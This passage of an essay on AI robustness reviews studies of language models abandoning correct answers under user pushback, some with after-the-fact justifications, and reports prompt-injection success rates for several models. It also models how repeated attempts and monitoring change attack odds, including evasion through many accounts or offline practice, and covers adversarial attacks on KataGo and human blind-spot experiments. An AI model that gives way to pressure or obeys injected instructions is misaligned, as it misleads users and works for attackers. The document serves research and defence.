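Claude 4.5 was right in 86% of the rounds, but it gave up more than half of its right answers at some point in eight messages. Many of these lapses were temporary. In every model, the most common pattern was to switch to a wrong answer, keep it for at least two rounds and then return to the right one. This recovery helps a user who continues the conversation, but an attacker who wants the wrong answer can stop as soon as it appears.

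Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five types:

- Self-doubt means that the model gave up its answer after a simple question or a bare disagreement (338 cases).
- Social conformity means that it gave way to claims of expertise, consensus or agreement (337).
- Suggestion hijacking means that it adopted the wrong answer the user proposed, often with a justification made up afterwards (155).
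- Emotional susceptibility means that it gave way to disappointment or insults (278).
- Reasoning fatigue means that its answers kept switching back and forth as the conversation went on (239).

The researchers stress that self-doubt and social conformity make up half of the failures, but this is partly because five of the eight messages belong to those two types and only one belongs to suggestion hijacking. Per message, proposing a wrong answer was the most or second most effective attack on every model. This agrees with the results on mathematics problems, where a wrong number did more harm than a stray fact. The models also had different weak points. Claude 4.5 was especially sensitive to claims that most people disagreed, the GPT models were more sensitive to emotional messages and insults, and 44 of Grok-4.1's 101 recorded failures came from suggestions. An attacker who knew which model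 they faced could choose the message that worked best on it.

The researchers then tried a defence that had helped models without reasoning training. It estimates a model's confidence from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and writes that estimate next to the answer in the conversation. A model should be less likely to abandon an answer marked as 95% confident. The defence did not help reasoning models. In a closer test on GPT-5.1, average accuracy was 98.5% without the defence and 98.3% or 98.4% with it, depending on how the researchers estimated confidence. Replacing the estimates with random numbers gave 98.9%. These gaps are too small to show that random numbers are better, but they suggest the estimates carried little useful information.

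The confidence estimates clustered around 93.5% whether or not the answer was right. They scored 0.57 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Li and colleagues suspect that writing out a long justification makes a model confident whether or not the justification is sound. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances failed in much the same way. In both cases the estimate should have flagged the system's errors, but it came from the same judgement that was wrong.

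Better training may not remove the conflict between resisting pushback and recovering from blind spots. The third premise requires a system to reopen its conclusions when someone points out a problem, and the word "Wait" helped models correct errors in Tsui's tests. "Are you sure?" works similarly, and it helps or harms depending on whether the first answer was wrong. A model that never changed its mind would be immune to pushback but unable to recover from a blind spot. A model needs to change its mind for reasons and ignore mere pressure, and none of the eight messages gave a reason. Li and colleagues began only from right answers, so they measured the harm from reconsidering but not the benefit.

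Li and colleagues also used a fixed script for their attack. They didn't adjust it to the model's replies or drop messages that failed, and they note that adaptive attackers remain untested. The shares in the table are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a determined person could do, at least on questions with four options and one right answer.

### Prompt injection in 2026

For prompt injection, developers now commonly report how often an attacker succeeds within one attempt and within a larger number of attempts.

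In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong injection got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate was 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%. By July 2026 the figures were much lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan test of injections:

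| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its competitors', which is a reason for some caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a separate test of models working in a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The article adds that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

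Robustness did not always improve with general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely harder to attack than its predecessor. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to attack than Opus 4.7, according to cozypet, a personal site that discusses Anthropic's report. With extended thinking on, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7. Opus 5 is more capable and more robust than Opus 4.8, which suggests that developers can improve robustness when they work on it directly.

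The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Because both the setting and the use of thinking differed, these results don't show whether thinking helped the model or the attacker. The controlled studies of thinking time are better evidence on that question, and they found that the answer depends on the task. The 2026 figures do show that extended thinking doesn't guarantee protection, since attackers often succeeded with it switched on.

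### The arithmetic of persistence

A defence that stops 72% of independent attempts has about a 96% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. To keep that chance below 1%, the defence would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts if the attacker makes ten, and about 99.99% if the attacker makes 100.

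Published results let one check how well the formula describes real attacks. The last column gives the rate that independent attempts would produce.

| Model and test | Success within 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
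| Opus 4.6, using a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Real attackers did worse than the formula predicts, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. The most likely reason is that some tasks leave an opening and others don't, so attacks quickly succeed on the easy ones and later attempts are spent on the rest. If 63% of the cases in the Opus 4.5 test were vulnerable, each attempt on those succeeded 7.5% of the time, and attempts on the others always failed, the overall success rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other assumptions might fit as well, but the example shows how a defence can hold indefinitely in some cases and fail after repeated attempts in others.

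Other kinds of dependence help the attacker, whose chance of success may rise with each try as they refine the attack. The formula also counts only the attempts up to the first success, and if the system doesn't change, further attempts take almost no effort.

### Monitoring and limits on attempts

Defenders reply that a model doesn't have to resist every attack by itself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Anthropic, Microsoft and Google combine measures to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. One of Microsoft's tools tracks where information came from and blocks some actions by fixed rules, whatever the model has concluded. Such rules provide an independent check, as counting liberties does in Go.

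Such safeguards lowered the rate at which attacks succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% for Opus 4.6 using a screen, VentureBeat reported. In coding tasks with Opus 4.8 and thinking on, they lowered the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to a later VentureBeat report. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that a combination of defences brings the rate for Opus 5 to about zero, though this is Anthropic's description of its own product.

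Monitoring also changes the arithmetic, because a failed attempt can give the attacker away. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failed attempt leads with probability $d$ to a block that ends the attack. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If the defence stops 72% of attempts and monitoring catches half of the failed attempts, the attacker succeeds before being caught about 44% of the time, compared with 96% for ten unmonitored attempts. If only 4.7% of attempts succeed, as with Opus 4.5, the same monitoring holds the attacker to about 9%, however many times they try. Noticing half of the failed attempts is much easier than stopping every attack, and people or other programs can do it afterwards.

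This works only if the defender can see the attempts and connect them. An attacker who uses many accounts, or plants instructions on many web pages, can make each attempt look like the first. An attacker may also practise where the defender can't see. KataGo's adversary trained against a copy that nobody was monitoring, and Rajeev and colleagues found their sentences on a cheaper model before trying them on R1. If anyone can download a model, limits on attempts give little protection, since the defender may see only the attack that works. If a model is available only through its developer, each attempt leaves a record, so the attacker has to find the blind spot before somebody notices the search.

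## Being caught twice: learning from a defeat

Noticing an attack protects a system in future only if something about the system then changes. The fifth premise of the argument from reasoning is that the system learns from its defeats, so the same trick does not work again. It could learn in three ways:

- within one encounter, by changing its approach partway through a game or conversation because of what has just happened;
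- across encounters, by remembering earlier ones or keeping notes on them;
- through retraining, when its developers change its weights.

A Go professional learns in the first two ways. KataGo learns only through retraining, so a trick that beats it keeps working until somebody trains a new network and people install it.

Retraining has worked well against attacks repeated move for move, but much less well when the opponent builds a ring of a different size or exploits a different mistake.

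### Practising on rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, started retraining it in December 2022. In 0.08% of its practice games, KataGo began from a hand-written position based on the adversary's strategy, so it had to play out a ring fight against itself. As players found other ring positions, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported in the forum thread *Go has been un-solved* that within two months the network's preferred moves and win estimates had changed greatly in many of these positions.

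The retraining worked against the original attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%). But after the researchers continued training the adversary against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues then did the same with the December 2023 network, which had trained on rings more than twice as much. Their new adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits, still by building rings.

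In February 2024 Wu added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers trained another adversary, which built an oblong ring larger than the original one. This adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that didn't involve rings. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and can't recapture, because the superko rule forbids repeating a board position. This brings a dead adversary group back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

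In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post that introduced the new attacks, Wu said the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the same shape often appears harmlessly in ordinary games where the moves come in a different order, so the network has had very few chances to learn when the shape is unsafe.

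Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand with rings, also won a game with the gift attack against the December 2023 network playing without search. But the attack needs more precision as KataGo searches more, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as difficult for people to learn.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Practising on known positions leaves a program open to attacks that nobody has found yet. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried alternating attack and defence. They trained KataGo against the original adversary, then trained that adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, to learn to resist the attack, and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill. This share was far larger than the few tenths of a percent in KataGo's main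 training, because the researchers were willing to give up some ordinary strength for robustness.

In every round, KataGo, searching 256 visits per move, soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was practising on. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary's play was weak. With at least 16 visits, it could usually still beat all the earlier adversaries. But the final adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move.

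The adversaries in these rounds all built rings, which differed in size, position, the stones around them, and especially the small group inside. A person would barely notice these differences, but what KataGo learned from one version did not carry over reliably to the next.

The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet build rings, and it learned to build them on its own. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how this adversary gets KataGo to form bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones separated by two empty points. These are usually strong connections, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the player can connect at the other. In one game the first joint appeared at move 24, and by move 102 KataGo's stones had formed a large ring. The adversary then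 threatens to split the joints. The researchers call this the atari attack, after the many stones that the adversary leaves in atari.

The attack almost always failed once KataGo used 4,096 visits, and further training did not change that. So the nine rounds did protect KataGo against some new attacks, provided it searched enough.

The last defence was the vision transformer, which trained only on games against itself and also lost to a retrained ring adversary. More surprisingly, the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the distance information must travel can't be the whole explanation.

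### What the retraining taught

Tseng and colleagues compare the computation that each new attack needed with the computation that had gone into its target.

| Defended program | New attack | Win rate | Computation, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| KataGo, trained on ring positions | Gift attack | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, after nine rounds | Ring with a very small group inside | 90% | 26% |
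| KataGo, after nine rounds | Atari attack | 81% | under 5% |

All of these win rates drop with more search. The researchers call a program training-compute robust if training an opponent that beats it takes a lot of computation, and none of these defences is strong by that measure.

One encouraging result was that learning to resist any fixed attack took much less computation than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. The target's total in the table also includes the long training that had already made KataGo superhuman, which is not counted here, so the two results are consistent.

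So the fifth premise is nearly true of KataGo if it concerns only the exact trick that won, since a modest amount of retraining almost stops that trick from working. But the argument from reasoning also requires the lesson to carry over to variations of the trick, just as a person who understood why the first ring was in danger would see the same danger in an oblong one without being taught again.

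Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explains why the lesson might not carry over. Ring fights vary enormously, depending on the size of the ring, the number and size of its eyes, the liberties of every group involved, whether the ring is also racing against a group outside it, and whether there is another ring inside it. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly and rarely produces rings. Wu suggests that an adversary will find one or two of the remaining errors more or less at random and exploit them, so training KataGo on those errors leaves many others uncorrected.

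People also start from ordinary groups when they judge a ring. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes the two-headed dragon, a looped group that is alive even though its two eyes look false by a common rule of thumb. The rule says that an eye is false, and so gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. People often misjudge this shape at first, but Wu says they usually pick up the concept quickly once someone explains it. He thinks neural networks rely much more on brute force and need to see enough examples of each variation.

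It is disputed whether this difference between networks and people will last. In the online discussion after Pelrine's wins, one participant pointed to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, in which larger models learned more from the same training data. If that trend continued, large enough networks might no longer need so many examples. Another replied that this would answer the Go result only if a language model could both play at a superhuman level and recover quickly from such attacks. The first participant was also unsure about the trend, and believed that brains learn from fewer examples than any existing network.

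Go programs may also be unusually poor at generalising because they learn only from positions and results. Nobody can tell KataGo in words that it counts some liberties twice. Language models can learn from explanations and sometimes learn habits that transfer widely, as Tsui's small model did when it learned to check its work. But a model that checked a ring of stones with a faulty method would still misjudge it.

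### Rings in 2026

It is hard to say how often KataGo's current networks lose to rings. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and the right surrounding features will make the network fail. Go Magic published the interview on 23 March 2026, but the conversation may be older, since the host refers to the research as a year or two old.

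KataGo has kept changing since researchers last trained an adversary against it. Volunteers still contribute practice games, and the project's site records more than 93 million in the current run. The site also lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, which it credits to an outside contributor and a company. The project has also released a network based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that this network makes fewer misreads in complicated fights, but AI Sensei sells analysis based on it, and the article gives no results for rings. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to expect a transformer to fix the problem by itself, though their transformer was smaller and weaker, and they did not rule out that a much deeper one would.

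In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started with a handicap of two free stones. Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his initial lead, worth about 18 points, and did not use a ring attack. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as calm and focused on territory.

The most recent networks with published results against adversaries trained to beat them are therefore more than two years old. A player copying the 2022 attack would probably do badly against a current network. A new adversary trained against that network would probably beat it, as happened with every defended network up to May 2024, but it might take more computation to train and win less often when KataGo searched deeply.

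### A professional with no memory

The same match shows how a person can learn between games. In the first game, KataGo answered Shin's opening with an unusual approach move. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move may have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. Shin lost his lead in the middle of the game and resigned after 245 moves.

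Two days later Shin answered KataGo's first move differently and steered the game into a long, well-known sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. That left KataGo fewer ways to surprise him, and IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* attributes the result largely to these opening decisions. He won the third game by 11.5 points. Three games are little evidence, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the large handicap he had. But he changed his plan within two days of a single defeat.

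One could object that it is unfair to compare people with KataGo and conclude that people are less exploitable. KataGo's opponent could play the same frozen program about a million times, and nobody can do that to a person. One participant in the online discussion imagined a program that plays a particular professional on a particular day, then travels back in time and plays again, millions of times over. A strong amateur then studies the games. The amateur might find that the professional has a mistaken idea about Go without realizing it, and makes the same oversight whenever a certain type of position comes up. The participant was not confident of this and thought the search might also find nothing.

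This objection weakens the common argument that professionals have no such blind spots because nobody has ever beaten them with a strange, repeatable trick. Nobody has searched for one in the way Wang and colleagues searched KataGo. Playing a million games against a professional would take about 550 years if each lasted as long as Shin's second, which took nearly five hours. The adversary could also query KataGo's network on any position, which a time traveller could not do with a human player.

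A defender could reply that rivals have strong incentives to find such tricks and do prepare for particular opponents. Chess players sometimes choose an objectively second-best line because they expect one opponent to go wrong in it. This can win a game, but the opponent then studies the line. Such preparation also usually exploits difficult positions, whereas KataGo failed to rescue its ring in positions a beginner might have handled.

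The memory wipe doesn't show that a professional would fall for rings. Wiping their memory after each game doesn't change what they can do during a game. In every one of the million games, the professional could notice that the surrounding stones were themselves surrounded, count the liberties, and play a rescuing move. The thought experiment removes only the fifth premise and leaves the first three in place. A million games would be a good way to find blind spots that survive a professional's own deliberation, if there are any, but the thought experiment doesn't establish that there are.

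It doesn't refute the fifth premise either. If a professional became exploitable only after losing their memory, that would mean memory was protecting them. A blind spot that takes a million attempts to find does a person little harm, because the time machine is fantasy. But software is quite often in the situation the thought experiment describes, facing repeated attempts with no memory of the earlier ones.

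### What a deployed language model remembers

By default, a language model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Within a conversation, it can use everything written so far, including a user's correction or its own remark that something went wrong. Some people hesitate to call this learning because the weights don't change. One participant in the Go discussion preferred to describe it as pointing the model towards a task it could already do. For the fifth premise, how long the effect lasts matters more than what it is called. A model that sees through a trick on the third message may resist it for the rest of that conversation, but an attacker can start over in a new one within seconds.

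This problem is worse because thousands of copies of a model may be running at once with the same weights, and a trick that works on one will tend to work on the others. Their answers vary somewhat because models usually choose words partly at random, but a blind spot is by definition a consistent error. Among people, a trick that fools one professional may fail on another who learned from different teachers. An attacker can also practice on one copy and approach the real target only once the trick works.

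Developers can give a model something closer to a professional's memory by letting it save notes and read them in later sessions. For such notes to stop a trick from working twice, several things have to go right:

1. The model has to find out that it lost. In Go the result is public, but a model that followed instructions hidden in a web page may finish the task believing that it did well.
2. It has to identify the cause. KataGo's defeat would teach the wrong lesson to a player who concluded that the opening was at fault.
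3. The note has to be general enough to cover the next variant, without making the model suspicious of harmless inputs.
4. The model has to recognise that the note applies, which is the problem of noticing again.

Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment with trick questions bears on the second and third conditions, because the models usually repeated the same type of failure after writing themselves advice. They did so within a single exercise, with the advice fresh and the rules stated, which should be easier than applying an old note to a disguised attack. But the models had to diagnose their failures alone, and their notes might improve considerably if a person reviewed them or a program checked them against the outcome.

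Notes also give attackers another target. If a hostile web page can get a model to save a false lesson, the model will carry that lesson into later sessions, where it looks like the model's own experience.

A fair test would follow the Go experiments. An agent would lose to one ring attack, study the game with whatever tools and notes it normally has, and then face the same attack again. Next it would face the oblong ring, the ring with a tiny group inside, and the ring made of bamboo joints. Tseng and colleagues have already trained adversaries that form such a series. If the agent resisted only the repeat, it would have learned about as much as KataGo did, but if it resisted the whole series after a single defeat, it would have learned what people seem to learn from a few examples. The gift attack could test whether it had grown more careful in general or had only learned about rings.

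Retraining remains the most reliable of the three for language models. Having many copies helps, because a company that updates a model on its own servers changes every copy at once, whereas human players learn of a trick one person at a time. Developers can also add a filter or an instruction within hours, without changing the weights. As in Go, blocking one fixed attack may be quick.

Until the fix arrives, the attack keeps its success rate. If attackers make $a$ attempts a day with a trick that works with probability $p$, and the developer takes $t$ days to notice and fix it, the expected number of successes is

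$$a \times p \times t$$

If 1,000 attempts are made each day and 5% succeed, a 15-day delay allows 750 successes and a two-day delay allows 100. A professional who remembers the first defeat would lose only once. Most of the delay may come from noticing the problem, which took Anthropic about three months with its test runs.

Fast updates also deprive the attacker of a stable target. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs this way, by continuing to update the program while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. Each of their adversaries trained against a frozen network, so none faced this defence. It would suit a model that people can use only through its developer. It can't protect a model that anyone can download, because the attacker can keep the old version, practise on it for as long as necessary, and then use the resulting attack on everyone who hasn't updated.

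## Do people notice their own blind spots?

The argument that general reasoning can let AI systems notice and recover from their blind spots is modeled on people, who are assumed to do the same. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption by giving skilled people problems designed to mislead them. More recently, researchers have used neural networks to look for weaknesses in human vision and decision-making.

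### Chess experts who thought they were looking for something better

Once a familiar solution comes to mind, people often stop seeing other ways to solve a problem. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In a 1942 experiment, Luchins had people practise one method on five puzzles about measuring water with jugs. He then gave them a similar-looking puzzle that needed a simpler method, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a control group that had not practised.

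Luchins' participants were not experts after only five puzzles. To test whether expertise protects people from blind spots, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave 34 strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position contained a smothered mate, a pattern that all good players know, in which a player gives up the queen so that one of the opponent's own pieces blocks the king's escape. The smothered mate takes five moves, but a less familiar line wins in three.

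The players thought aloud, and all of them saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who didn't find a shorter win got a nearly identical position with a black bishop on a different square, which prevented the smothered mate but still allowed the three-move win. The last column of the table shows what 12 other experts, who had seen both solutions, predicted for the original position.

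| Players | Number | Found the three-move win | Found it once the smothered mate was impossible | Predicted to find it in the original position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 100% | – | – |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% | 59% |

Every player who missed the shorter win was able to find it once the familiar win was removed. To measure how much the familiar win had hurt performance, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players only the position without it. International Masters did about as well with the familiar win present as players rated 600 points (three standard deviations) lower did without it.

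Stronger players were less affected, and not because they looked for longer. Grand Masters found the shorter win after a median of 7 seconds, while the players who missed it gave up after 8 or 9. The researchers think the strongest players knew the less familiar pattern well enough to recall it that quickly. The groups were small, and in the researchers' statistical model, an average Grand Master has only a 64% chance of finding the win. But a second experiment, with 36 other experts and four other positions, showed the same trend. Grand Masters and International Masters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%.

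Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet then recorded where players looked in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). According to their later summary, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), the experiment used two new groups of Candidate Masters. Nobody who saw the position with both solutions found the shorter one, while everybody who saw the altered position did. The researchers had identified the squares that mattered only to the smothered mate and those that mattered only to the three-move win. The players who missed the shorter solution said they had looked for one, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares of the smothered mate.

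These players had more help than someone in a real game, because the instructions told them to look for a better answer. They tried, but they kept searching around their first idea, much as KataGo's search favours moves its network already prefers. They also mistakenly believed they were looking for alternatives, so a person's sincere report of having done so is weak evidence that they did. Similarly, the language models that Yang and colleagues tested stopped to check their work but examined only steps within the wrong problem.

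The effect continued after its cause was removed. Players who had first seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to solve the altered version, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who had seen only the altered version.

A lesson learned from one position can also mislead people in the next. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one opening saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a bishop on a different square spoils it. All judged both correctly. In the next position, the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had moved, which made the plan good again. Only four players, all Grand Masters, recognized this. Most of the others mentioned the plan and rejected it. The fifth premise requires a system to learn from its defeats, but these experts learned a rule that was slightly too broad.

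### When the familiar idea loses

Players in the smothered-mate experiment could miss the three-move checkmate and still win with checkmate in five. KataGo, by contrast, lost games it had been winning. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested how people do when the familiar idea is a blunder.

In one study, 17 chess experts and 17 novices had up to three minutes for each position. In each position, one corner of the board suggested a well-known checkmate that didn't work, and the best move was elsewhere. In one position, the tempting move toward that checkmate was still good. Eight experts and eight novices chose it, so the experts did no better than the novices there. In three other positions, the tempting move lost pieces or badly weakened the player's position. No expert chose it there, and most novices avoided it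 too.

Eye movements followed the same pattern. Players who chose the good but inferior move kept looking at that corner until they answered. When the move was a blunder, both groups gradually looked away from it.

This is better evidence for human robustness than the smothered-mate result is against it. People seem to get stuck when nothing contradicts their first idea, and to recover when working through the idea shows that it fails. But the blunders were probably easy to refute within a few moves. A ring in Go may take dozens of moves to capture, so a player who relied on reading ahead might also miss the danger.

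### Illusions and rulers

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than a line of the same length with the arrowheads reversed. Someone who measures the lines learns that they are equal but still sees one as longer.

People can therefore recover from a blind spot without fixing the faculty that causes it. A carpenter who trusts a tape measure will cut two boards to the same length even if they look different. Reading the tape also takes eyesight, but lining up an edge with a mark is a much easier judgement, and the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion don't disturb it. Counting liberties one at a time helps a Go player in the same way.

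This makes the third premise easier to satisfy than it may seem. A system's intuition could go on misjudging rings forever, as long as the system counted liberties whenever a ring mattered and let the count decide, even when its intuition disagreed. KataGo's network received liberty counts but failed to let them override its intuition.

Illusions offer less support for the second premise, that the system notices when it needs to check. Nothing about the two lines looks suspicious, and most people know of the illusion only because someone measured such lines and told others. People have found out about all the famous illusions, so these are a poor guide to how often people are wrong without finding out. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1949 experiment in which Bruner and Postman showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a black three of hearts. Even after looking for one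 second, people reported many of the cards as having their usual colours.

### Images built to fool machines

An attacker who alters a photograph to fool an image classifier typically uses the classifier's parameters to work out how to change each pixel, and nobody has the parameters of a human brain. But images that fool several networks often fool others the attacker has never had access to. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested whether such images also fool people.

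Researchers altered photographs to mislead ten image-recognition networks at once, for example into labelling a cat as a dog. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they added a layer that blurs an image away from its centre, as the eye does. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what it showed.

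Any alteration makes a photograph slightly harder to recognise, so the researchers included two controls. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which damages the picture about as much but shouldn't push it towards a particular label. In the other, neither answer was right. For example, a participant choosing between cats and dogs might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks. This tested whether the alteration influenced which wrong button they pressed. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that altered images that transfer well between networks also influence people's choices.

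The short exposure was essential because it made people err often enough for small effects to show up, and it left the brain little time for the feedback that normally refines a first impression. The researchers also kept the changes small enough that a person with unlimited time would still see the original object. This was like testing KataGo with almost no search. The result suggests that human vision at a glance shares some weaknesses with image classifiers, but a longer look removes errors of this kind. The changes were also visible to people, whereas attackers can fool a classifier with invisible ones.

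In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Across eight experiments on five sets of images, people tended to pick the machine's label over the alternatives, even for patterns that other researchers had described as completely unrecognisable to humans.

This could mean that people and networks see alike. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* questions that reading because such images seem to show an obvious difference between them. It matters more for noticing blind spots that a participant can think a machine would call a pattern of lines a school bus without seeing a bus. People can thus sometimes predict another system's mistakes. They were much worse at this in chess, where experts greatly overestimated how many of their peers would find the three-move win. One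 said that no Master would miss it, but nine of the 11 Masters did.

### An adversary trained on people's choices

Chess problems and illusions are fixed traps, whereas KataGo's adversary learned by playing against its target. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to that with people. Training an adversary directly on human participants would have taken too long and needed too many of them, so the researchers used a stand-in:

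1. They recorded people's choices in an ordinary version of a task.
2. They trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.
3. They froze this network and trained an adversary against it, rewarding the adversary when the network behaved as intended.
4. They had the adversary play new people, recruited online.

In the simplest task, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. The adversary had to make people prefer one particular square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. The stand-in had learned from 484 people. When another 157 people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The adversary did this mostly by placing the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose that square,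 and using up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it.

The second task had 350 turns. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary could only choose the order of the shapes, without seeing how each person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 mistakes with its order and 9.5 with a random one. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

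The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

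These weaknesses carried over from the people in the training data to strangers, so an attacker does not need to practise on the person they want to manipulate. The attack was still specific to people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target square 73.4% of the time, but got the stand-in for people to choose it only 58.1% of the time.

The participants may have reasoned well. Someone who goes left after seeing most of the rewards there is drawing a sensible conclusion from evidence that an opponent has selected. Under the fifth premise, learning is a protection, but in this task the adversary gained its influence through learning, and a person who ignored the rewards would have been immune. In the second task, the adversary caused only about two extra mistakes in 350 turns. The tasks were simple and low-paid, and the adversary was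 hidden, so the experiments show little about people who suspect manipulation and have time to investigate it.

### Tools, rules, other people and time

A sceptic of the argument from reasoning can take all this as evidence that people have blind spots too. The chess players did reason, but only within their first idea. Bilalić and colleagues also cite research in which people kept trying a method that had repeatedly failed, which counts against the assumption that people reliably learn from failure.

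One could reply that the experiments removed most of what people normally rely on. Elsayed and colleagues' participants had a fraction of a second to look. The chess players had no computer or colleague to consult, and no feedback that their answer wasn't the shortest. Outside the laboratory, people measure, look things up and sleep on a decision. A company that requires a phone call before paying into a changed bank account doesn't need its staff to recognise every fraudulent invoice.

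These supports help only when they aren't prone to the same mistake. All 11 Candidate Masters missed the three-move win, so asking another Candidate Master to check would probably not have helped, just as a vote among copies of a language model doesn't remove an error they share. A Grand Master or a chess program would have helped, as would someone who had never learned the smothered mate but was strong enough to find the three-move win.

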